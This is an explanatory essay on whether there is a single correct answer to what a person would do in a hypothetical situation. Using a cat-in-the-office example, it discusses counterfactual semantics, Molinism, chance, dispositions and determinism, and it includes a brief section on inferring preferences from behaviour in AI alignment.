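# Whether there is a single correct answer to what a particular person would do

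## What does it mean to ask what a particular person would do?

A woman is working at her desk, and someone asks what she would do if a cat came into the room. She might stroke it, put it out, or glance at it and go on typing. Most people assume that one of these answers is right, even if nobody, including the woman, can say which. They may be less sure that there is a single right answer if the question is what she wants.

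The question about the cat is a conditional. Its "if" part, the antecedent, describes the situation the woman is imagined to face, and the other part describes what follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), conditionals about hypothetical situations are important in philosophy, linguistics, psychology, history and artificial intelligence. On one influential but much disputed analysis, to call a wine glass fragile is to say that it would break if someone dropped it. Everyday descriptions of people, such as calling the woman easily distracted, seem to be claims of the same sort.

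### Forecasts, interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose the office door is open and the neighbour's cat is out on the landing. A cat may well come in within the next minute, so answering the question means making a conditional forecast, which is a prediction of what she will do if something that may still happen does happen. The forecaster may use everything that the cat's arrival would reveal. If cats get in mostly on days when she has propped the door open because she is bored and wants company, a cat's arrival is a sign that she is in the mood for one, and the forecaster should think it more likely that she will stroke it.

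Now suppose that an experimenter intervenes by carrying a cat up the stairs and putting it down on the carpet, regardless of the state of the door or the person's mood. The cat's presence is no longer evidence about her mood, because the experimenter put it there. The answer may therefore change even though the question sounds the same. A researcher who has only watched cats wander in has good evidence for the forecast but should be careful about applying it to the intervention. In *Probing counterfactual thinking without counterfactual language*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in psychology between conditional thinking, which means inferring unobserved events from observed ones, and hypothetical thinking, which means working out the consequences of an action that nobody has yet taken.

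The question can also be about the past. Suppose no cat came yesterday, and someone asks what she would have done if one had come at three o'clock. A counterfactual, in the sense used here, is a statement about what would have happened in a situation that did not occur. The observer can draw on the rest of yesterday: she had a document due at four, she snapped at a colleague who knocked at ten past three, and she went home with a headache. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning can take from human causal reasoning, discusses a patient who took a drug and recovered, and what would have happened without the drug. The recovery and any later tests provide information about this patient that nobody had when the treatment began. Similarly, the headache is evidence about her state at three, even though it came on later.

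It can be hard to tell whether someone is thinking about the future or about an altered past, and Rose and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two in children. In their story, Granny drops two objects, two friends catch one each, and the child decides which friend gets the only thank-you sticker. The sensible choice is the friend who prevented the worse mess. But a child who can see from the start that one basketball is above a carton of eggs can predict the damage without thinking about how the past might have gone. So in the last version, Rose and colleagues revealed where the objects would have landed only after the friends had caught them. They conclude that genuine counterfactual thinking may be present by about age five, while younger children may succeed on tasks that can be solved by looking ahead. This finding is about how people reason and doesn't settle what makes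 their conclusions true.

Philosophers often apply "counterfactual" to any conditional of the "would" form, including some whose antecedent may be true. For example, someone who says that if Jones had taken arsenic he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing now may be arguing that Jones did take it. *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model* (2025) uses the word much more narrowly. It treats the question of what would have happened if a student had taken Test B as a question about an alternative, which becomes counterfactual only when taking Test A has permanently ruled out Test B. On that usage, many questions about cats and desks concern alternatives, since somebody can still bring a cat tomorrow, but a question about what would have happened if somebody had brought one at three o'clock yesterday is counterfactual.

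Grammar makes a difference too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which is true given that Kennedy was shot, with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which is false as far as anyone knows. Suppose the cleaner found no cat in the office last night. "If a cat came in yesterday, it went out again" is then a safe inference from what she found. "If a cat had come in yesterday, it would have gone out again" is a guess about what the cat and the cleaner would have done.

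### Four separate doubts about the answer

Someone who doubts that there is an answer about the cat may be doubting any of four things. The mildest doubt is about whether the question is well specified. When someone says that an unstruck match would have lit if struck, they assume without saying so that there was oxygen, the head was dry and there wasn't much wind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes that example from Nelson Goodman, and adds one from W. V. Quine about Julius Caesar in charge during the Korean War. Two speakers could both be right if one says Caesar would have used the atom bomb, in a conversation about his brutality, and the other says he would have used catapults, in a conversation about his choice of weapons.

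"A cat came in" leaves as much open, since the cat could be a kitten or a large tom with a torn ear. Adding detail can also reverse the answer, and adding more can reverse it back. If a cat came in, she would attend to it. If a cat came in while she was on the phone to her manager, she would not. If a cat came in while she was on the phone to her manager and the cat was sick on the keyboard, she would. Philosophers call such a series a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel. The solution is to describe the situation more fully. Nobody can describe a situation completely, but the description only has to cover what would make a difference to her.

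Even after the questioner has settled on a cat, an hour and a telephone call, the question may still not have one correct answer. A question is determinate if it has one correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. Whether she blinked an even number of times yesterday afternoon is determinate, though nobody will ever know the answer. But those blinks took place, and it is less obvious what could make a statement true if it is about an act she never performed. Theories of counterfactual truth differ on this.

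Whether anyone can know the answer depends on the evidence. An answer is identifiable if the available kind of evidence fixes it, given stated assumptions. Learning about the headache can improve an observer's estimate of what she would have done at three o'clock, but it does not change what she would have done. Since nobody can rerun the afternoon, the question about yesterday may have a determinate answer that is not identifiable.

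The correct answer could also be a probability distribution over acts rather than a single act. Perhaps even someone with complete knowledge of her and the room could truly say only that there is a seven in ten chance that she strokes the cat, where chance means an objective probability rather than a degree of ignorance. That answer would be just as determinate as a single act, because any other probability, such as six in ten, would be wrong.

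People do vary when they face the same choice again. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes one way this can happen. Two options may be incomparable for a person, meaning that she finds neither better but doesn't find them equally good either. If she has to pick anyway, she may pick at random, and an observer who assumes that she can rank everything will think her reversals are irrational. Stroking the cat and finishing the paragraph might be incomparable for her in this way. The variation alone would not show that she chose at random, because something small and unnoticed may have swayed her each time.

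Ordinary objections often confuse these doubts. "It depends on the cat" means that the question is underspecified, which can be fixed by describing the cat. "Nobody could possibly know" may well be true, but there could still be a correct answer. "She might stroke it and she might not" is the most ambiguous, since the speaker may mean that he cannot tell or that the outcome would be a matter of chance. Some theorists hold, controversially, that "she might stroke it" is simply the denial of "she would not stroke it". On that reading, anyone who says that she might do either is denying that there is one thing she would do.

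### What she would do and what she wants

A person's policy is a function that gives her action, or the probabilities of her actions, in each situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write a policy as π: S → A, where S is the set of situations and A the set of actions. The question about the cat concerns the policy's output in one situation. A situation can include the whole history that led up to it, so seeing a cat that scratched her last week is a different situation from seeing a cat she has never met.

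Preferences are harder to determine. *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, by the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), holds that a preference in economics is, roughly, a person's own comparison of the options, taking into account everything that matters to her. On this view, someone who prefers stroking the cat to typing ranks it higher, all things considered, and that ranking is a state of mind rather than a movement of the hand. Hausman rejects revealed preference theory, which ties preferences to choices, as completely untenable. Still, an observer has to rely mainly on choices, and Benavoli and colleagues grant that it is more realistic to assume that only choices are observable.

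Formal work represents a person's preferences with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann use scores from −1 to 1, so R: S × A → [−1, 1]. They connect the scores to behaviour with a planner, a function p that turns a reward function into a policy, p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring action describes someone who never makes mistakes, while other planners describe people who are forgetful, impulsive or short-sighted. The table shows the policy beside the reward function for the cat example, with invented scores.

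| Question | Formal object | Entry for "a cat comes in while she is typing" |
|---|---|---|
| What would she do? | Policy | She strokes the cat (or: strokes it with probability 0.7, goes on typing with probability 0.3) |
| What does she want? | Reward function, standing in for her preferences | Stroking the cat 0.8; going on typing 0.3; putting the cat out −0.5 |

The claim under examination is that there is a single correct answer to what a person would do, whether or not anyone knows it, but there may not be one to what she wants. This is because several incompatible reward functions, each paired with a suitable planner, may fit every entry in her policy. For example, a woman who likes cats and acts on her likings could behave exactly like a woman who would rather be typing but gives in to every distraction.

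Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), posed a version of the problem without the practical obstacles. Given unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was wide open when he wrote. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and prove that a policy alone does not determine a unique reward function.

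Both of these concern what behaviour reveals, so the woman may still have determinate wants that other evidence, perhaps from her brain, would disclose. Charlie Steiner doubts even this in *Goodhart: Endgame*, an essay on AI systems that learn human values. He suggests that the exact state of a person's brain may still allow different inferences about what the person wants, and that more than one may be acceptable. Stuart Armstrong (2019) writes in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that an agent's having certain preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose. The asymmetry therefore has a weaker form, about what observers can infer from behaviour, and a stronger one, about whether there is a single truth to infer. The other half of the asymmetry, that the world does settle what she would do, is so far an assumption.

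This matters for AI systems designed to learn preferences from behaviour. Benavoli and colleagues describe assistance games, formal models in which a machine must satisfy preferences that only the human knows, and the human's behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. They note that developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. If the asymmetry holds, such a system could predict every choice a person would make, and its designers would still have to decide which choices it should help with and which it should treat as mistakes.

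## What could make an answer about unperformed behaviour true?

"She typed a paragraph" is true because the woman typed one. No cat came into the office yesterday, so if "she would have stroked the cat" is true, something other than an act of hers must make it true. Most answers start from a theory that the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Alan Hájek says that philosophers agree on this theory to an unusual extent, but he argues against it.

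### The closest world with a cat in it

A possible world, in this theory, is a complete way that things could have gone, and the actual world is one of them. Some worlds are closer to the actual world than others, which for Lewis meant more similar to it. A world in which the neighbour's cat wanders in at three o'clock, and the woman has the same deadline and the same fondness for animals, is closer than one in which she grew up terrified of cats. It is true that she would have stroked a cat at three o'clock if she strokes it in all the closest worlds in which a cat comes in then.

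This explains why extra detail can reverse the answer. In the closest worlds with a cat, she isn't on the phone to her manager. Adding the phone call to the antecedent moves the question to more distant worlds, where she may behave differently. On the main rival theory, the strict analysis, the claim that she would stroke the cat is true only if she strokes it in every world that the speakers treat as possible, however distant. Its defenders explain the reversals as changes in what the speakers treat as possible. They have some evidence for this, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a series of this kind sounds much worse backwards. Once someone has said that she would have ignored a cat during the phone call, it is awkward to say flatly that she would have stroked a cat if one had come in.

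Stalnaker held that whenever the antecedent is possible, exactly one world in which it is true is the closest. Lewis disagreed, because he thought that two worlds could tie and that sometimes there might be no closest world at all. Suppose that a line one inch long had been longer. However small an increase one imagines, a smaller one would be more like the actual world, so the search for the closest world never ends. Lewis therefore defined truth without mentioning a closest world. If A > C stands for "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", then A > C is true when either

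- A is impossible, or
- some world in which A and C both hold is closer than every world in which A holds and C does not.

Stalnaker replied that in most contexts such tiny differences in length don't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes a stronger defence. If closeness worked as Lewis supposed, the longer line would be under 1½ inches, under 1⅓, under 1¼ and so on for ever. Together these statements seem to entail that a line longer than an inch would be no longer than an inch.

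Ties matter more for the woman and the cat, since shifting the cat's path across the carpet by a millimetre probably won't change what she does. If she strokes the cat in one of two equally close worlds and keeps typing in the other, then "she would have stroked it" and "she would not have stroked it" are both false on Lewis's theory.

### Either she would have stroked it or she would not have

Stalnaker's theory rules out that result. He accepted conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A > C or A > not-C is true. Everyone agrees that if a cat had come in, she would have either stroked it or not stroked it, because she does one or the other in every world where a cat comes in. Conditional excluded middle adds that either "if a cat had come in, she would have stroked it" or "if a cat had come in, she would not have stroked it" is true. If exactly one world is closest, the principle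 follows, because in that world she either strokes the cat or doesn't.

Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle, using an example of Quine's about the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. Neither "if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" nor "if they had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French" sounds true, though one of them should be if a single world is closest. Lewis and some other theorists also accept duality, the principle that "might not" is the denial of "would". Together, the two principles make "she might have stroked it" equivalent to "she would have stroked it", at least where a cat could have come in, so one of them must be wrong.

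Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. Someone who denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom seems to be telling you that you would die. More generally, "not: if A, would C" appears to mean the same as "if A, would not C". *Illusions of Commutativity*, by Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, re-examines this evidence. It also points out that this equivalence matters because it suggests that for every coin nobody flips, there is a fact about how it would have landed.

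Another argument for the principle comes from probability. Suppose nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. Most people put the probability that it would have landed heads at 50 per cent, and the same for tails. The two statements cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is the sum, 100 per cent. That is hard to explain unless one of them has to be true. Mandelkern also uses judgements of probability in *Talking about worlds* to argue for conditional excluded middle and against duality.

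Stalnaker dealt with the Bizet and Verdi case by arguing that the standard of similarity is vague and applying a technique called supervaluation. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the standard precise, false if false on every one, and neither if the results differ. Suppose one acceptable standard gives more weight to yesterday's deadline, and in the closest world by that standard she goes on typing. Another gives more weight to her habits with cats, and in the closest world by that standard she strokes the cat. "Either she would have stroked it or she would not have" is true on both standards. "She would have stroked it" and "She would not have stroked it" are each true on only one, so each is neither true nor false.

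A person can therefore accept conditional excluded middle and still deny that the question about the cat has one correct answer. Stalnaker took this view of coins. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, quotes two stories in which Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about a fair coin. In one, a thief takes the coin after they toss it but before they can look, so one of them is right about how it landed. In the other, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says neither is right in the second story unless some further fact settles the matter.

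If the doubt comes from having two standards of similarity, the questioner could remove it by saying whether to hold fixed the person's mood or her habits. But if the outcome of a coin toss is a matter of chance, more detail about an untossed coin would not settle how it would have landed.

### What the grounding objection asks for

Robert Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, asked what such a further fact could be for free human acts. In this debate, an act is free only if nothing logically or causally determines that the person will do it. Adams took the problem from a dispute that began between Jesuits and Dominicans in the 1580s about how God can govern history without taking away human freedom. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows for certain how any free creature, real or merely possible, would choose in any circumstances, and arranges the circumstances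 accordingly. The Jesuits called this knowledge "middle knowledge", and philosophers who defend it are called Molinists.

The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story in the First Book of Samuel. David is in the city of Keilah when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. If the answers had been plain predictions, they would have been false. The Jesuits read them as conditionals, such as "if David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city".

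Adams considers what could make that conditional true. It can't correspond to an actual siege, because none took place. Saul's attack isn't logically necessary, and if the circumstances caused him to attack, he would not be acting freely. The remaining candidates are Saul's intentions and character, and he did apparently intend to besiege the city. But a free agent can act out of character, change his mind or fail to do what he intends, so Adams argues that these facts support only the claim that Saul would probably besiege the city. That was enough for a prudent David to act on, but Molinism requires God to know what would definitely happen.

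Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, had already objected that to accept "he would probably besiege it" is to accept, with some doubt, that "he would besiege it" is true. Adams answers that "probably" describes how likely the siege would have been. If David had stayed, there would definitely have been facts about Saul that made a siege probable. Similarly, someone who says that the woman would probably have stroked the cat may be describing how strongly she would have been inclined to do so, without guessing at a hidden fact about what she would have done.

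Molina's explanation was that God's mind is so perfect that God understands more about free creatures than there is in them to understand. Suárez thought this absurd, since nobody can understand more about a thing than there is to be understood, and Adams agrees. God's intelligence has no bearing on how the conditional can be true, which is what needs explaining. Suárez instead proposed that each possible person has a basic property of being someone who would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation. On his view, nothing else about the person or the world explains why they have this property rather than the opposite one. Adams says he has no idea what such a property would be, but admits that it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

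Alvin Plantinga, who revived the theory in the twentieth century, appealed to closest worlds. Adams replies that overall similarity can give the wrong result. The world most like ours in which David stays may be one in which Saul leaves the city alone, since later history can then go on much as it did. Similarly, the woman finished her document on time yesterday, so the most similar world with a cat in it would be one in which she ignored the cat and still finished on time. Nobody would take that as a reason to think she would have ignored it. Lewis said that approximate similarity in particular facts should count for little or nothing. If the ranking uses only what seems relevant, such as causal laws and people's characters, the closest world adds nothing to the grounds Adams has already examined.

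Later Molinists questioned whether these conditionals need a ground at all. William Lane Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, argues that it is far from evident that they need truth-makers (things in the world that make them true) or, if they do, that they lack suitable ones. *Craig On The Grounding Objection To Middle Knowledge* (2004) maintains that the objection still stands. Richard Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, argues more modestly that Adams has not shown the conditionals to be necessarily false, and concedes that he himself has not shown them to be possibly true.

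Some truths do seem to have no truth-maker. "There is no cat in the office" is true because of what the office lacks. Still, for it to be false, the office would have to contain something it doesn't. If Suárez is right, two worlds could match in every event, every law and every trait of the woman's character, and differ only in whether she would have stroked the cat. That is consistent, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that such differences exist.

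Another defence is that foreknowledge has the same problem, because a prediction about a free act also concerns something that does not yet exist. David Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, rejects this defence because the two cases differ significantly. One difference, which Adams describes, is that a prediction that a person will stroke a cat tomorrow can be true because tomorrow she does, whereas no act ever corresponds to a counterfactual about what she would have done yesterday.

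A conditional forecast can be right by luck in the same way. If a cat comes in this afternoon and she strokes it, Stalnaker and Lewis both count "if a cat came in, she would stroke it" as true, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world. Actual behaviour can also support claims about slightly different circumstances. In an example of Plantinga's, a mayor has accepted a bribe of $35,000, and Adams agrees that he would also have accepted $36,000, since another thousand dollars would not have put him off. Similarly, if she stroked a tabby yesterday, she would presumably still have stroked it if it had worn a different collar. If no cat came, her actual behaviour doesn't support such a claim in this way.

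### Hájek's case that she would not have done any one thing

Hájek goes further than Stalnaker. He thinks that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false of the untossed coin, because it had a chance of landing either way. He makes the same argument about most ordinary counterfactuals. He says that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, because under quantum mechanics a person who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down.

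Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen, because assuming that it is leads to a contradiction. A version of his argument uses cats. Suppose that a thousand cats visit the woman, that she has a 0.99 chance of stroking each one, that the visits don't affect one another, and that a chance of 0.99 is high enough for "would". Then she would stroke each cat, and if each of these things would happen, they would all happen together, so she would stroke all thousand. But the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is about 1 in 23,000. The chance that she leaves at least one cat alone is therefore far above 0.99, so she would leave at least one alone, which contradicts the conclusion that she would stroke them all. Hájek shows that raising the threshold doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the same problem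 arises with more trials.

He also argues that if the coin has a chance of landing tails, then it might land tails, and it seems inconsistent to add that it would land heads. He calls the "would" statement false, where Stalnaker would call it indeterminate, because the "might" statement is definitely true and whatever conflicts with it is definitely false.

Hájek thinks most ordinary counterfactuals would be false even without chance, because their antecedents are too vague. He imagines a fragile glass with one tough spot on its base. It is false that the glass would break if struck, since someone might strike it there. Likewise, "a cat came in" covers a cat with a live snake in its mouth, which she would not stroke. On his view, one such case makes the whole conditional false, just as it is false that if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy.

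The principle is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample about a Spain that preferred the Axis to the Allies but wanted above all to stay neutral. It seems true that if that Spain had joined either the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis, even though it would not have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies. In any case, this kind of vagueness is a fault in the question. Hájek accepts that under deterministic laws a sufficiently exact antecedent can yield a true counterfactual, but he complains that people never say anything so exact. Someone can ask whether there is a correct answer about the cat without being able to describe the cat that precisely.

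The argument from chance is harder to rebut. One response is to include the chance in the answer, as in "if a cat had come in, there would have been a 0.7 chance of her stroking it". Hájek grants that such statements can be true, and he thinks they explain why people can make false statements that leave out the chance without being challenged. They may also explain the 50 per cent judgement about the coin. On his view, neither "heads" nor "tails" has any probability of being the true answer, but speakers may be reporting the chance that the coin would have landed heads.

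He doubts that a free act has any definite chance of happening, because frequencies are normally good evidence of chances, and a person can make the frequency of her own acts whatever she likes. If he were right, even the answer in terms of chance would fail for the woman and the cat. But the argument seems weak, because even if she can stroke every cat from now on, there might still be a definite chance that she will want to on a given afternoon.

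A second response is that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context, and that in ordinary conversation nobody is considering people who jump and fail to land. Hájek replies that counterfactuals don't behave like other statements that depend on context. A host who says "all the beer is in the fridge" can stand by it when the conversation later turns to all the beer in the world, but a speaker who hears about the chance of not landing feels some pressure to take back "I would come down". That chance existed before anyone mentioned it. Even if Hájek is wrong, context helps only with possibilities that people can reasonably ignore. It may allow "she would have noticed the cat" to be true, but it does little to support "she would have stroked it" if there was a three in ten chance that she would go on typing.

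Defenders of conditional excluded middle can deny that "might" and "would" conflict. Stalnaker proposed, and Keith DeRose developed, the view that "she might not have stroked it" usually means that, for all the speaker knows, she would not have. That can be true even if she would have stroked it, although asserting both sounds odd, just as it sounds odd to say that it's raining and it might not be. Hájek objects that anyone who knows the coin's behaviour is a matter of chance knows there is no hidden outcome to be ignorant of. He adds that DeRose has shown only that the "would" statement could be true, and that something would still have to make it true.

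### Can her present dispositions settle it?

A person's dispositions seem a more ordinary basis for such an answer than Suárez's basic properties. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the woman may be fond of cats even if she never meets another one. Dispositions also exist before anyone decides whether to bring a cat. Adams argues that someone deciding whether to do something, who asks "what would happen if I did this?", needs an answer that does not depend on the decision.

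The proposal fails if being disposed to stroke cats simply means that she would stroke one, because that is the fact that needs explaining. The disposition has to be something she has independently of the conditional, such as a state of her brain, and she has to have been in that state at three o'clock yesterday, the time the question is about.

Even then, a disposition may be too weak to settle what someone would have done. Adams is puzzled by the case of a butcher who has meat for sale and no reason to refuse a customer. It seems certain that the butcher would have sold Adams a pound of ground beef, although he would have been free not to. Perhaps there was a tiny chance of a refusal that people ignore, or perhaps his character and habits would have caused him to sell it. A third explanation is that they would have made the sale certain without causing it, but Adams finds this the least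 plausible because he cannot see what kind of certainty that would be. So a disposition that leaves more than one act open supports only "she would probably have stroked it".

A disposition can also be present without having any effect. A glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, but it would not break if someone dropped it. Philosophers call such a disposition masked. While the woman is on the phone to her manager, she is as fond of cats as ever, but she would leave the cat alone. A prediction of what she would do has to consider everything acting on her at the time, not just her fondness for cats.

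A harder problem arises when the antecedent would change the disposition. Suppose she is now disposed to stroke any cat she meets, but this cat would knock over her coffee on its way in, and she would be too annoyed to touch it. Philosophers call a disposition like this finkish, because the conditions that should trigger it would remove it first. Or suppose she has no interest in cats now, but the sight of a thin, wet one would win her over. In both cases, her disposition before the cat arrives gives the wrong answer about what she would do.

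We could instead appeal to the whole state of the woman and the room, together with how that state would develop once the cat was there. A claim about how it would develop is another counterfactual, so either something else must make it true or it must follow from the laws of nature applied to the whole state. If it follows from the laws, her dispositions are only part of what makes the answer true, and the laws may allow only one act or leave several open with different chances.

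Suppose two outcomes remain open even after the questioner has described the cat, the hour and everything else that matters. The person has a 0.7 chance of stroking the cat and a 0.3 chance of going on typing. The table shows what follows on each view. For Lewis, it assumes that worlds where she strokes the cat and worlds where she goes on typing tie for closest. For Stalnaker, it assumes that no acceptable standard of similarity favours one kind of world over the other.

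| View | "She would have stroked it" | "Either she would have or she would not have" | Is there one correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suárez | True or false, though perhaps only God knows which | True | Yes, a single act |
| Stalnaker, with supervaluation | Neither true nor false | True | Not a single act, though the chance may be determinate |
| Lewis | False | False | Not a single act, though the chance may be determinate |
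| Adams | Not true | Not true | Only that she probably would have |
| Hájek | False | False | The chance, if a free act has one |

Only Suárez can identify a single act as the correct answer in this case, and he has to add a fact that nothing else explains. If the laws and the full situation left her only one thing to do, that act could be the correct answer on all four of the other views, though Adams would add that it would not have been free.

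## Does the physical state of the world fix one answer?

If the world is deterministic, exactly one future follows from a complete physical state with a cat in the doorway, and in it the woman either strokes the cat or doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. "Fixes" means that a full description of the state and the laws logically entails what follows. But it is hard to say which complete state the question is about.

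### What physics needs before it can answer

A complete state covers much more than the woman and the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors because the blue light of Sirius catches her eye. A month earlier that light was still outside the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would have left it out. To fix what the woman does in the minute after the cat arrives, the description has to include everything within a light-minute of her, about 18 million kilometres in every direction. Almost none of it will affect what she does, but a phone call from across town might.

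The description also has to be exact about where everything is. The philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that it must include a statement that nothing else exists that could interfere. Finally, there have to be laws without exceptions. Nancy Cartwright and some other philosophers of science deny that there are any, and if they are right, determinism is false.

But determinism doesn't have to be perfect. If particles popped into existence for no reason once every thousand years, determinism would be false, but the laws of nature could still fix what happens in an office between 3:00 and 3:01.

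A chaotic system can have a unique future, so chaos theory has not refuted determinism, though people sometimes think it has. If someone puts a round obstacle on a frictionless pool table, two shots in almost the same direction will follow very different paths after a few bounces. Nobody could measure a shot's direction finely enough to predict its path for long, but under Newton's laws each shot still has only one path.

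The same complete physical state may allow more than one future, even if the laws of physics are exact and contain no randomness. John Norton describes a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome with a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system, and nothing in an everyday setting such as an office is much like it.

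### Getting the cat into the room

No cat came into the office at three o'clock yesterday. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the actual past together entail that no cat would come in. So in any world where one does, either the past was different or something broke one of our laws. Deterministic theories in physics usually work in both directions of time, so the state at three o'clock also fixes every earlier state. A world that obeys our laws and has a cat in the office at three must therefore differ from ours at every earlier time.

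The mathematical laws can be applied to states that never occurred, so the question has meaning even if, as some people object, only one thing could ever have happened. The essay *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* suggests replacing one chunk of atoms with another and running the laws from there, as if the world were a board in the Game of Life, a simulation whose simple rules work on any starting pattern. Nothing in nature could make the replacement, but the calculation has a definite result.

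The result may answer a different question. To find out what would have happened at a picnic if it had been cloudy, someone might replace a block of clear air with a rain cloud. The people at the picnic would then see a cloud appear from nowhere and be alarmed. Likewise, if a cat replaces a cat-shaped volume of air on the carpet, the woman will see it materialise and may well scream. That would be the right answer for a cat that appears out of thin air, which was not the question. Putting the cat behind her chair would only delay the problem, since she would want to know how it got past a closed door.

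David Lewis's solution was to make a smaller change a little earlier. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he ranked worlds by several standards. The most important is to avoid large and widespread violations of our laws. The second is to make the region that matches our world exactly as large as possible, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations. The closest world with a cat in it is then exactly like ours until shortly before three, when a few extra neurons fire in the brain of the neighbour's cat and it turns towards the open door instead of going downstairs. Afterwards everything follows our laws again, and the cat walks in. Lewis called an event like the extra firing a small miracle because it breaks our laws, though it need not break the laws of the world where it happens.

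The timing is a compromise between keeping the miracle small and matching actual history for as long as possible. A miracle at the last moment would have to be large, because it would have to move or create a whole cat, while a miracle at breakfast would lose hours of exact match for no benefit. Lewis's method keeps the woman's deadline, her mood and everything else about her as they were, except for whatever the cat's approach changes. If the laws allow for chance, a miracle may not be needed, since the cat might have turned either way.

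One can also reason backwards from the cat to what must have been different before it came. In an example Lewis discusses, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and then Jack would have helped. Lewis called this second kind of reasoning backtracking. He thought people normally avoid it unless something in the conversation prompts it.

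Suppose the woman keeps her door shut except when she is bored. Someone who backtracks will say that if a cat had come in, the door would have been open, so she would have been bored and would have stroked the cat. Someone who follows Lewis will imagine that the latch slipped while she was busy, and may conclude that she would have gone on typing. The two can give these different answers while agreeing about the laws and everything that happened yesterday. The backtracker is doing something close to forecasting what she will do given that a cat comes in, while the follower of Lewis is doing something closer to asking what she would do if an experimenter let one in.

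Lewis wanted his ranking to keep the past the same without a special rule. He thought it did, because a small miracle is enough to depart from actual history but only a large one could bring the world back to it. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this fails for processes that normally run in only one direction, such as an egg cooking in a pan. An egg can uncook only if its molecules move in exactly the right way. If we make a tiny change to the pan after the egg has cooked and run the laws backwards, the molecules no longer move that way, and we get a past in which nobody cracked the egg into the pan, followed by a future exactly like ours. That world also needs only a small miracle, so Lewis's ranking gives no clear reason to prefer a world that shares our past.

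We can still ask about the cat by specifying that everything up to a minute before three stays as it was. But that condition comes from us, and physics determines only what follows from it. Other philosophers would rather keep the laws intact and let the past differ microscopically from the beginning, in whatever way makes the cat turn towards the door. To anyone in the building, their version and Lewis's would look the same until the cat turned, so the choice between them should rarely affect what the woman does.

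### Three ways for a cat to come in

"A cat came in at three" still leaves many physical states to choose from. Suppose there are three ways in. The neighbour's cat could stroll in from the landing, in which case the woman has a 0.9 probability of stroking it. It could jump through the window and knock over a plant, which would reduce the probability to 0.3. Or a colleague could carry it in and stand there waiting for a reaction, and then the probability would be 0.7. Her overall probability of stroking the cat is the average of these figures, weighted by how much each way in counts:

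P(strokes) = w₁ × 0.9 + w₂ × 0.3 + w₃ × 0.7

The table shows two sets of weights. All the numbers are invented.

| Way in | Probability that she strokes it | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strolls in from the landing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Jumps through the window | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Arrives in a colleague's arms | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Overall** | | **0.68** | **0.50** |

The first weights give 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.68, and the second give 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.50. Other weights could give any answer from 0.3 to 0.9. So two people could agree completely about the woman and still disagree about whether she would probably stroke the cat.

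Under deterministic laws, the same thing happens within each row. For any exact state, she either strokes the cat or doesn't, so a probability of 0.9 must mean that the states in which she strokes it carry nine-tenths of the weight. The questioner can keep dividing the rows, by the cat's speed or the angle of its tail, but the weights disappear only when a single exact state is left, and nobody can describe a state that exactly.

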